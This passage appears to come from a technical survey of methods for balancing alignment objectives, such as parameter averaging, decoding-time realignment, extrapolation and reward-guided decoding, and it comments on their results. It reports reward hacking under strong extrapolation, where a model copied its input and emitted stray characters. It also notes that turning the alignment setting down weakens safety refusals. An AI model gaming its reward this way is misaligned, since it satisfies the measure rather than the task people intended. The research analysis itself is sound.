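For their main text experiments, Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, and trained low-rank adapters with reinforcement learning. In two of the experiments, the model summarised news articles or Reddit posts, with one reward model favouring complete summaries and the other factual ones. They trained an expert on each reward, averaged the experts' parameters with coefficients varied in steps, and compared the results with models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. On a plot of the two rewards, the averaged models lay above the line between the experts and close to the directly trained models. Their hypervolume was slightly worse than that of the directly trained models on news and slightly better on Reddit posts.

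Results were similar for answers to technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, and an equal average of four assistant experts also worked. However, the reward models for these tasks all measure whether a response is adequate and differ mainly in their architecture and training, so they are closer to several measurements of one objective than to conflicting objectives. None of these experiments tests helpfulness against harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about the trade-off that matters most here.

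Rame and colleagues' image experiments tested conflicting rewards more directly. They tuned a captioning model on several automatic measures of how well a caption matches captions written by people. Tuning on one of these, METEOR, made the other scores worse, and when METEOR was one of the two rewards, training on the combined reward beat averaging. In another experiment, averaging two image generators tuned for similar aesthetic tastes beat training on both rewards together, but the results got worse when they added a reward that tended to be high when image quality was low. They accept that averaging will probably do less well when rewards are fully opposed, because the experts would end up further apart and the rewards' curvatures would differ more.

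Opposing changes can also cancel out. When Rame and colleagues tuned three models to locate small, medium and large objects in pictures, respectively, averaging their parameters equally only recovered the accuracy of the starting model. This may reflect the task more than the method, since training directly on the combined reward did no better.

Averaging sometimes beat direct training on the same mix of rewards. Rame and colleagues speculate that averaging several training runs also smooths out some of the random variation between them. That would be a benefit of averaging in general, not evidence that the averages contain the true optimum. In the captioning experiment, combining the experts' predictions did better than averaging their parameters but took twice the computation.

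### The theorem against averaging

Shi and colleagues formulate the hypothesis behind rewarded soups as the claim that, for any preference weights, the best model's parameters are some average of the experts' parameters. They prove that, for the usual KL penalty and almost all the other penalties they consider, this claim is false for some network, reference model and set of rewards.

The closed form suggests why averaging parameters can miss the best model. Apart from a constant, the best model's logits are the weighted average of the experts' logits. As the coefficients change, the averaged parameters of two experts move along a straight line, but the resulting logits generally follow a curve, which need not pass through the best model's logits.

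The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, not how common they are or how much they reduce reward. Experts trained from a real language model may rarely resemble those cases. Shi and colleagues add that even when the best model is one of the averages, the relationship between a user's weights w and the right coefficients can be complicated, so using w directly as the coefficients may still give a worse model.

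They also describe how averaging could go wrong inside a language model. An attention layer computes two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, each using its own parameter matrix. It multiplies queries by keys to set how much each token draws on the others. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves every product unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But if one expert has the original matrices and another has the reversed ones, averaging them equally makes both matrices zero, and the layer gives every token the same attention.

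How bad this is depends on how far apart the experts are. Take a single query parameter q and a single key parameter k. The average of the two experts' products differs from the product of their averages by exactly

(q₁ − q₂)(k₁ − k₂) / 4

If one expert has q = 2 and k = 3, and the other has q = −2 and k = −3, both products are 6 but the averaged model's product is 0. If both experts instead start at q = 2 and k = 3, and tuning moves one to 2.1 and 3.1 and the other to 1.9 and 3.2, their products average 6.295 and the averaged model's product is 6.3. The error is only 0.005 because it is proportional to the difference between the experts in q times their difference in k, and both differences are small.

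Rame and colleagues rely on this kind of closeness. They argue that a shared, well-trained starting point keeps the experts close, and note that linear mode connectivity does not hold for networks trained from scratch. When the experts are close, their logits are approximately linear in their parameters, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the logits. Parameter averaging then approximates MOD with less computation, and should produce similar results, including the error that MOD makes by mixing one token at a time.

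Shi and colleagues identify one case where averaging the experts' parameters gives exactly the same result as averaging their logits. This happens when the experts differ only in the final linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits.

The KL penalty limits changes in a model's outputs, so it does not guarantee that the parameters stay close. The model with reversed attention matrices has a KL divergence of zero from the original, although many of its parameters are very different. Experts stay close because they start from the same point and training is fairly short. When Rame and colleagues doubled the number of passes over the data for news summaries and captions, averaging still worked well. But the original summarisation run had only two passes, so this does not show whether averaging would work after much heavier tuning.

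Averaging fails badly when the coefficients put the model far outside the range between the experts. Shi and colleagues tried coefficients of 5 and −4 on two 7-billion-parameter experts, which puts the new model beyond the first expert by four times the distance between the two. In their example, the averaged model repeated one word over and over, while MOD with the same coefficients still produced sentences.

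### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied parameter averaging to preferences about style and content in *Personalized Soups*. They defined two opposite preferences on each of three dimensions: responses could be understandable to a primary-school pupil or only to a PhD student, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A simulated user picks one preference from each dimension, which gives eight combinations. They trained six experts from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned model, with one expert for each preference, and averaged the parameters of the three that matched each user.

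For training, GPT-4 compared two responses to each of 10,000 prompts on a single preference, such as conciseness. To evaluate the models, GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared responses to 50 other prompts on each of the user's three preferences. A model won a comparison if it did better overall, and the researchers discarded ties. The table gives each method's average win rate, in per cent, against the other five.

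| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without further tuning | 44.04 | 42.36 |
| Standard RLHF on general quality | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Conditioned model, trained on all eight combinations | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Averaged experts | 55.23 | 55.29 |

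GPT-4 preferred the averaged experts to the conditioned model in 53 per cent of direct comparisons, but human judges preferred them in only 44 per cent. With at most 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, the sampling error on a win rate is at least 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-4's preference could easily be chance. The human result deserves more trust, partly because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. Apart from the conditioned model, the averaged experts beat every other method in both evaluations, which is a good result for models that were not trained on the combinations.

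Averaging had a clearer advantage when Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They trained two new experts and kept the old ones, but had to train the conditioned model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the averaged experts in 59 per cent of the decided comparisons. Jang and colleagues did not report human judgements for this test, and GPT-4 had already favoured averaging more than people did.

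Jang and colleagues present these preferences as conflicting, but they never averaged the two experts from the same dimension. A user could ask for friendly and concise responses but not for something between friendly and unfriendly. Some combinations still conflict, such as very informative responses that a young child can understand. But each user either had a preference or did not, so the study does not test whether moving a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6 has a predictable effect. Personalisation also had a drawback, since the standard RLHF model did best when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead.

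### Training experts to be averaged

Xie and colleagues still average parameters, but they train each expert on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant, as in their two-parameter example. If s is the dominant reward's share, the first of two experts trains on s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂ and the second on (1 − s)·r₁ + s·r₂. With more than two objectives, the other rewards split the remaining 1 − s equally.

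The user's weights no longer work as coefficients, because each expert already represents a compromise. Xie and colleagues look for coefficients that combine the experts' reward mixtures into the mixture the user wants. Writing those mixtures as the columns of a matrix B, they solve w = B·a, so that a = B⁻¹·w. With two objectives, this gives

a₁ = (w₁ − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1)

and a₂ = 1 − a₁. At s = 0.7, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the first expert unchanged, and a user with equal weights gets an equal average. This step matters. In a question-answering test that traded factuality against completeness, averaging the new experts with the user's weights as coefficients did worse than ordinary rewarded soups.

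Training on mixtures can reduce reward for users with strong preferences. At s = 0.7, a user who cares only about the first objective gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which put the model outside the range between the experts. These coefficients are much less extreme than the 5 and −4 that made averaging fail in Shi and colleagues' test. In the two-parameter example, where s = 0.6, such a user gets coefficients of 3 and −2, and the resulting model scores −0.87 on r₁, while the ordinary expert for r₁ scores 0. Training on mixtures improves the middle of the front in this example but worsens the ends.

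The developer also has to choose s. If s is too low, the experts are so similar that averaging them gives little control. Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, trained each version for a fifth of the full run, and kept the best. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups traded humour against helpfulness better than the other expert-combining methods they tested, but that its results were sensitive to s. They also object that, like rewarded soups, it assumes linearity in the parameters.

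In Xie and colleagues' own tests, Bone Soups had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups on all six pairs of objectives, including helpfulness and harmlessness. The tests used LLaMA-2 7B for assistant and summarisation tasks and a smaller model for question answering. Reward models and GPT-4 did all the scoring. Xie and colleagues also moved the merged model 10 to 50 per cent further from its starting point, choosing the distance on validation data. Some of the gain may come from this extra distance, since a model that moves further in the direction of its training often gets a higher reward.

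## The case for one setting that turns alignment up or down

An operator with only one tuned model can still choose how far its responses depart from those of the reference model. Developers usually set that distance by training models with several values of β and comparing them. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), a method from Liu and colleagues, replaces the extra training runs by mixing the tuned model with the reference model at each step of generation. One number, the strength setting λ, controls the mix.

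The method follows from the closed form for a tuned model. Let p be the optimal model for a KL penalty of strength β, so that p/p₀ is proportional to exp(r/β). Training at strength β/λ would instead give a model proportional to p₀ · exp(λr/β), and exp(λr/β) is exp(r/β) raised to the power λ. Replacing exp(r/β) with the ratio of the two models gives

p_new ∝ p₀ · (p/p₀)^λ = p^λ · p₀^(1−λ)

The reward has dropped out, so the operator does not need a reward model. Models trained on the same reward at different strengths are all weighted geometric means of the reference model and any one tuned model. Taking logarithms turns this into a rule for logits:

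λ · (tuned logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference logits)

A λ of 0 gives the reference model and a λ of 1 gives the tuned model. Setting λ to 0.5 approximates training with twice the KL penalty. When λ is above 1, the reference logits have a negative coefficient, and the mix extrapolates beyond the tuned model to approximate training with a weaker penalty.

For example, with the helpfulness expert from the toy case at λ = 2, the full answer has an unnormalized weight of 0.705²/0.5 = 0.994, the answer with cautions has 0.220 and the refusal has 0.007. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the last row of the table.

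| λ | Full answer | Answer with cautions | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.289 | 0.091 | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| 1 (helpfulness expert) | 0.705 | 0.257 | 0.038 | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.180 | 0.006 | 1.90 | 0.28 |

As with MOD, the rule is only approximate when applied one token at a time. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Rescaling the combined probabilities to sum to 1 discards a factor of 0.89 at λ = 0.5 and 1.64 at λ = 2, but about 179 at λ = 10. The approximation should therefore be good for λ between 0 (the reference model) and 1 (the tuned model), and can become very poor when λ is far above 1.

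### Comparison with retrained models

Liu and colleagues compared the mix with models they had trained at other strengths. In the simplest test, they tuned T5-small, a small text model, to summarise news articles. The reward was 0 if the summary's length fell within a target range and −1 otherwise. As λ rose, the mix and the retrained models received similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. Summary quality fell in both cases because the reward measured only length. A model could get the full reward by copying the article and stopping at the right point.

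In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues tuned T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human preferences and β = 0.1. They set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and retrained models at the corresponding values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a much more capable model, compared the summaries for 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixes and the retrained models generally agreed well, even above λ = 1. With both methods, some settings above 1 beat the original tuned model, so its KL penalty had been too strong. When the researchers tuned the model with DPO instead, the mixes correctly indicated that a stronger penalty would be better.

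These results support using DeRa to find a good β, but they don't show that it closely reproduces the retrained models. A λ of 1 is the tuned model itself, so only five of the six settings test the approximation. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. On this measure, the gap between the mix and the retrained models grew as λ increased, which they attributed to extrapolation.

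Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation. A developer can avoid this by using DeRa only to choose a strength, and then training one model at that strength. Liu and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They varied λ from 0 to 2 and tested the model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. The original setting scored about the best, but λ = 0.5 came close. A model retrained at the equivalent β of 0.2 had almost the same MT-Bench score as the original and was better at maths.

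### Going past the tuned model

Extrapolation helps when training stopped short of the best trade-off, for example because the developer chose too large a β. Responses then keep improving for a while as λ rises above 1. But the reward that λ scales only partly matches what people want, so a high enough λ leads to reward hacking, just as a very small β does in training.

Liu and colleagues saw this when they tuned a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as natural prose without adding any claims. At very low λ, the model added claims. At λ = 2, it kept to the arguments it was given. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. Copying adds no claims, so it probably earned a high reward, but the task was to rewrite the lists as prose. The evidence consists of example responses, and the reinforcement learning used only 60 training prompts.

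The stray characters may also appear because extrapolation magnifies small accidents of training. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.0001 and tuning happens to double it. At λ = 10, the rule multiplies the reference probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises it to about 0.1 before rescaling. A model that picks such a token about once every ten steps cannot write a coherent sentence.

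In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested DeRa at λ = 2 on four newer models that they had tuned with DPO. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult prompts) and scores for the first turn of MT-Bench.

| Model | Arena-Hard, λ = 1 | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 | MT-Bench, λ = 1 | MT-Bench, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | 58.0 | 8.21 | 8.59 |
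| Llama3.1-8B | 26.2 | 36.3 | 7.66 | 7.74 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.6 | 19.8 | 6.98 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.6 | 9.9 | 7.49 | 7.09 |

Both larger models improved considerably on Arena-Hard, while the smaller ones had mixed or worse results. The small models' results may be unreliable, because the paper gives both identical scores on a third benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

Zhu and colleagues also avoided running two models by training a single model to reproduce the mixed predictions. Their reference model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and their tuned model was a version of it that other researchers had tuned on maths problems. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the reference model scored 80.2 per cent with an average of 4,699 tokens per response. Training towards λ = 1.5 matched the tuned model's accuracy of 85.2 per cent with slightly shorter responses, averaging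 2,982 tokens. Training towards λ = 10 shortened responses to 2,713 tokens, but accuracy fell to 81.6 per cent.

The setting, λ, can also be negative. Zhu and colleagues tuned part of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer after little reasoning, then used a negative λ to push it away from that behaviour. It reasoned for longer, and its accuracy on three maths tests rose by nearly 4 per cent on average over the original model.

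### Extrapolating the parameters

A developer can apply the same idea to parameters. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start from a reference model with parameters θ₀ and a tuned model with parameters θ₁, and compute

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

This corresponds to λ = 1 + α and, like parameter averaging, gives a single model to run. Zheng and colleagues call the method ExPO and justify it with a first-order approximation. If Ω(θ) measures how well a model with parameters θ matches human preferences, then for small α

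Ω(θ₂) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α · ∇Ω(θ₁) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Extrapolation therefore helps if Ω was still rising in the direction of tuning when training ended. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, partly because the KL penalty limits how far training moves the model.

ExPO improved all twelve open models tested, which had 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, with α chosen between 0.1 and 0.5 using a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses with those of a GPT-4 baseline, win rates corrected for length rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.02 to 0.66. One 20-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points on AlpacaEval before the correction for length and only 2.4 after it, so much of its apparent improvement probably came from longer responses.

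Zheng and colleagues also tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on different shares of a preference dataset and then extrapolated each version. The reference model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.7 per cent.

| Share of preference data | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after extrapolation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 | 8.4 |
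| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 | 2.8 |

The extrapolated model tuned on a fifth of the data beat the model tuned on all of it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the gain shrank at 40 per cent because the model had learned that raters prefer longer responses. Even a small α then made its responses much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. This is plausible, but the model tuned on all the data should have had the same problem, and it gained slightly more. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

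ExPO worked only when the two models were related in the right way. Extrapolating from a model without instruction tuning through its instruction-tuned version made responses worse. Extrapolation did not help with two models tuned separately from the same base, and it easily led to collapse with two models built on different bases. In these cases, moving along the line between the models need not improve responses. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) disputes part of this, reporting that extrapolation can also work for supervised fine-tuning.

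### Extrapolating a training run

More recent work applies extrapolation to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most parameters change at a nearly constant rate during this training. For a typical parameter, a straight line explained about 80 per cent of the variation over training, compared with about 40 per cent in supervised fine-tuning. This might help explain why ExPO worked for preference tuning but not for instruction tuning, although the study did not cover preference tuning.

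Wang and colleagues extrapolated from two checkpoints of the same run to predict a later one. Extrapolating the logits beat the standard trained model by 4.2 per cent on average across maths and coding tests. Extrapolating the parameters helped up to a point and then hurt. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a maths competition peaked around predicted step 900. They explain that two checkpoints give an imperfect estimate of each parameter's rate of change, and that extrapolating further multiplies the error.

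Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, try to reduce this error by keeping only the main direction in which each parameter matrix moves during early training. They fit a line to the movement in that direction and extend it. With 15 to 20 per cent of the usual training, their method scored 71.6, 85.6 and 87.4 per cent on MATH with three models, compared with 71.5, 85.5 and 88.5 per cent for full training. ExPO scored 2 to 4 points lower than their method, and extrapolating the logits scored roughly 3 to 4 points lower than ExPO.

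That ranking conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, where mixing parameters did worse than mixing logits. Neither version is clearly better in general.

Wei and colleagues also show that extrapolation can fail badly. Using the first 50 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model, their prediction for step 400 scored 86.2 per cent, but their prediction for step 1,000 scored only 22.7, far below the untrained model's 73.9. Using the first 125 steps raised the score at step 1,000 to 85.6. With a 4-billion-parameter model, however, the prediction for step 1,000 was worse when based on 125 steps than on 75. An operator therefore has to test each model to find the safe range of λ and should not let users set it outside that range.

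### What one setting cannot separate

Changing λ scales everything the model learned from tuning, including unwanted side effects. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built the setting into a single model by adding one layer and tuning only that layer on general preference data. The model processes each prompt with and without the layer and mixes the two sets of logits. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods (TruthfulQA).

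| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | Llama3.1-8B, maths | Llama3.1-8B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

A user of the Qwen model who wants more truthful answers has to accept worse maths. With Llama, maths improves at first and then declines as the user turns the setting up, so the best setting depends on the model as well as the user. Turning the setting down weakens all the effects of alignment, including a safety-tuned model's refusals.

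With the extra layer, Qwen's score on the second turn of MT-Bench fell from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 5.58 at λ = 2. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* attributes the drop to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations, but the design of the extra layer is a more likely cause. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised the score to 7.80, and DeRa at λ = 2 raised it to 8.28.

More fundamentally, λ cannot change the balance between objectives. In the equal-weights model from the toy case, the full answer and the refusal have the same combined reward, so the full answer remains 2.5 times as likely as the refusal at every value of λ. Raising λ to 2 increases the probability of the cautious answer from 0.414 to 0.538, and reduces that of the full answer from 0.419 to 0.330 and that of the refusal from 0.167 to 0.132. A user who wants more refusals and fewer full answers needs different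 preference weights.

Using separate experts lets users set both the balance between objectives and the strength of alignment. Liu and colleagues show that each expert can have its own λ, with the remaining weight going to the reference model. In the toy case, a strength of 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives probabilities of 0.239, 0.501 and 0.260, so refusals become slightly more common than full answers. *PEO* (2025) does something similar with parameters, averaging the experts and then extrapolating by a different amount for each objective. Both approaches again require a tuned model for every objective.

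## The case for steering an unchanged model with weighted reward models

The main argument for reward-guided decoding is that it saves money, because developers train only small scoring models and leave the large model unchanged. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that many researchers cannot afford to train a 65-billion-parameter model. They steer one with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, which they also use to steer a smaller model.

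Most methods of this kind use the same formula:

p(next token) ∝ p₀(next token) · exp((w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)/β)

This is the closed form for a tuned model, applied one token at a time, with the unchanged model as the reference. Each v is the reward a scorer predicts on one objective if the response continues with that token.

### Scoring an unfinished response

Ordinary reward models learn from finished responses, so their scores for half a sentence can be misleading. For example, "Sure, here is how" could begin dangerous instructions or a sensible warning. Lin and colleagues say that methods that apply these models to unfinished text are often inaccurate. DeAL (2024), an early method, completed the candidate continuations before scoring them, which requires much more computation for every token.

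The toy case shows what the score should be. Suppose that β = 1 and that the model starts both kinds of answer with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry". After "Sure", the reference model gives the full answer with probability 0.625 and the answer with cautions with probability 0.375, so the average harmlessness reward is 0.56. Putting that average into the formula gives a refusal rate of 51 per cent, but the harmlessness expert's rate is only 44.5 per cent.

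The average is too low because it assumes that the unguided model will write the rest of the response. A guided model would usually choose the cautious answer after "Sure". The correct score is

v = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations)

For "Sure" this average is 0.84, which gives exactly the expert's refusal rate. No one can compute it for real text because there are too many possible continuations, so the methods have to estimate the score or replace it with something easier to learn.

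### One scorer that takes the weights as input

GenARM, a method from Xu and colleagues (2025), uses a small language model as the scorer. The reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to its tokens, so every token has its own score and unfinished text poses no problem. Let q(y) be the scorer's probability for response y, and let b be a fixed constant. For each pair of responses, the training loss is

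−log σ( b · [log q(preferred) − log q(rejected)] )

This is the DPO loss without the reference model's probabilities. With several objectives, GenARM trains one scorer for each and generates from

p(next token) ∝ p₀ · q₁^(w₁/β) · q₂^(w₂/β) · …

GenARM is very close to prediction mixing because it multiplies the next-token probabilities of several language models. It makes the same kind of error as MOD by rescaling these probabilities one token at a time.

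Lin and colleagues object to using a separate reward model for each objective because every added model has to run at each decoding step, and reward models trained independently may conflict when combined. PARM replaces them with a single reward model that takes the preference weights as an input.

PARM feeds the user's weights into the scorer through a low-rank adapter. An ordinary adapter changes a large parameter matrix by adding B·A, the product of two thin matrices. PARM places a small square matrix W between them and adds B·W·A. One block of W is the same for every user, and another is a linear function of the user's weights. Each training step draws random weights, builds the matching scorer, computes the loss above for each objective and reduces the weighted sum.

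Lin and colleagues prove that, for fixed B and A of rank r, the middle matrix W lets the adapter vary in r² independent directions instead of r. The scorer can therefore change in more ways as the preference weights change. At any single setting of those weights, W adds nothing, because a developer could multiply it into B and obtain an ordinary adapter.

The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of risky questions with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained on 8,000 examples, tested 11 weightings on 1,500 more, and scored the responses with two public reward models. The unchanged model was Alpaca, with 7 or 65 billion parameters, and each scorer or expert had 7 billion. The table gives hypervolume and the average weighted reward, which is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ averaged over the weightings. The MOD entries for the 65B model use a variant in which small experts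 steer a large untuned model, which Shi and colleagues proposed but did not test.

| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | Weighted reward, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Weighted reward, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | not tested | not tested |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 121.73 | 3.46 |

GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a much lower weighted reward. It can reach good trade-offs, but a given set of weights often produces the wrong one. Its results cluster in some places and leave gaps in others, while PARM's are more evenly spread.

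Lin and colleagues attribute PARM's advantage to training on all objectives together, but their other results only partly support this. When they trained a single scorer with a simpler adapter, hypervolume was 101.81, barely above GenARM's, and the weighted reward was 1.62. Joint training therefore seems to explain about half of the gain in weighted reward and little of the gain in hypervolume, and the adapter seems to explain the rest. PARM's training also used two passes over the data, while the other methods used one.

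In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists several ways to do it. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines and suggests legal ways to save money. At equal weights, it offers steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught", but the steps are to make accurate claims, document them and seek legal advice. Lin and colleagues count such responses as both helpful and harmless. This one is less harmful than the first, but it is muddled and would not help the person who asked.

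A further test used much smaller scorers, with 1.1 billion parameters each, to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of assistant dialogues. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM and 42.92 for the small-expert version of MOD. Generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM, 48.4 with GenARM and 59.0 with MOD. Lin and colleagues claim that replacing k scorers with one makes inference k times faster, but here PARM took only about 20 per cent less time than GenARM, because the large model still has to run at every step.

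### Value models trained in rounds

Adding an objective to PARM means training the whole scorer again, which the separate value models of *MAVIS* avoid. A value model trained only on the reference model's text has the problem seen in the toy case, where it undervalues openings that lead to good responses the reference model seldom writes. MAVIS corrects this in rounds:

1. The language model generates responses that branch at random points, so that several endings share each opening.
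2. A reward model scores the finished responses, and each opening receives the average score of its endings.
3. A small value model learns to predict these averages.
4. The value model steers the language model, which generates better text for the next round.

In the toy case, one extra round is enough. The guided model gives the cautious answer 73 per cent of the time after "Sure", which raises the average harmlessness reward from 0.56 to 1.09. Subtracting the KL penalty for this change gives 0.84, the correct score. MAVIS treats that subtraction as optional, but leaving it out here would overvalue "Sure" and reduce refusals to 38 per cent.

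At each step of generation, the program takes the k most probable tokens under the unchanged model, uses every value model to score the text with each token added, and applies the common formula. Three objectives with k = 10 would need 30 predictions per generated token. These predictions come from small models and can run in parallel, but they still add computation.

The theory behind the rounds covers one objective at a time. *MAVIS* proves that each round improves the guided model if the value estimates are exact, in a simplified setting where future rewards count for less than immediate ones. Combining objectives adds the overestimate that Hunt and colleagues identified. In the toy case at equal weights, "Sure" scores 1.34 instead of the correct 1.22, which lowers refusals from 16.7 to 15.1 per cent. The error is small here but could grow over a long response with many points of conflict.

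The researchers steered Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with value models of about 1.1 billion. They first fine-tuned the Llama models on example responses, so "unchanged" here means unchanged by preference tuning. On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, MAVIS's fronts extended beyond those of MOD and rewarded soups, and they matched or exceeded MORLHF's with the 7-billion-parameter model. With that model, helpfulness took four rounds of training, harmlessness three and humour two.

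These results probably overstate MAVIS's advantage, because the researchers kept adding training rounds until it earned a higher average reward than the baselines on the test prompts, with a similar or lower KL divergence. The comparison still shows that value models can reach these rewards without excessive divergence, but it is weaker evidence of how MAVIS would do on new prompts.

Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, also judged responses to 100 prompts with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged each pair in both orders.

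| Compared with | Unchanged model | MAVIS win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | Llama 2 7B | 56.5 |
| Rewarded soups | Llama 2 7B | 67.5 |
| MOD | Llama 2 13B | 59.5 |
| Rewarded soups | Llama 2 13B | 62 |
| PARM | Alpaca 7B | 52 |

With so few prompts, the result against PARM can't be distinguished from a tie. The difference in reward-model scores was clearer at the ends of the front, where MAVIS scored 36 per cent higher on helpfulness and 22 per cent higher on harmlessness, even though PARM's scorer started from a 7-billion-parameter model. MAVIS lost to a conditioned model on Llama 2 7B, winning only 35.5 per cent of comparisons, but beat it on the 13-billion-parameter version.

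*MAVIS* concedes that its training is more complex, and may take longer, than tuning one language model per objective. This weakens the argument that value models are less expensive to train, though a developer with the resources to tune those language models might still choose value models for their performance or flexibility.

### Raising the worst-served objective

The methods so far assume that someone supplies the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, compute them instead, at each stage of generation, so as to help whichever objective is doing worst. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), treats generation as a game between the model and an opponent who picks the weights:

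maximise over models, minimise over weights: w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Each V is the expected reward on one objective. The opponent puts weight on the lowest, so the model can only do well by raising it. For any fixed weights, the common formula gives the best model. Substituting that model back in leaves a convex problem in the weights alone. Every local minimum of this problem is global, and a computer can solve it approximately in a few steps. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any objective with zero weight has an expected reward at least as high.

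In the toy case with β = 1, the opponent chooses weights of 0.27 for helpfulness and 0.73 for harmlessness. The model then gives the full answer and the refusal with probability 0.281 each, and the cautious answer with probability 0.439. It scores 1.22 on both objectives. Equal weights gave 1.46 and 0.96, so the lower score rises by 0.26 and the higher one falls by 0.24.

Comparing objectives like this requires rewards on a common scale. Adding 1 to every harmlessness reward makes no difference to a method with fixed weights, because the constant cancels. In RMOD, it makes harmlessness appear better satisfied, which raises the weight on helpfulness in the toy case from 0.27 to 0.76. Son and colleagues normalise the rewards in one of their experiments for this reason, but choosing a normalisation means judging which scores on different objectives are equally good.

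RMOD works on blocks of text to save computation. The unchanged model generates 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, and value models predict the reward each would lead to. RMOD then solves for the weights and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value. The value models are trained on the unchanged model's text, so they have the bias that MAVIS is meant to remove.

Son and colleagues report that the weights concentrate on the worst objective when the KL penalty is weak and stay nearly equal when it is strong. The exact solution in the toy case does the opposite. At β = 2.5, the model's outputs can barely change, so harmlessness stays lowest and receives all the weight. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52. Their approximate solver probably causes the discrepancy, because it starts at equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which shrink as the penalty grows.

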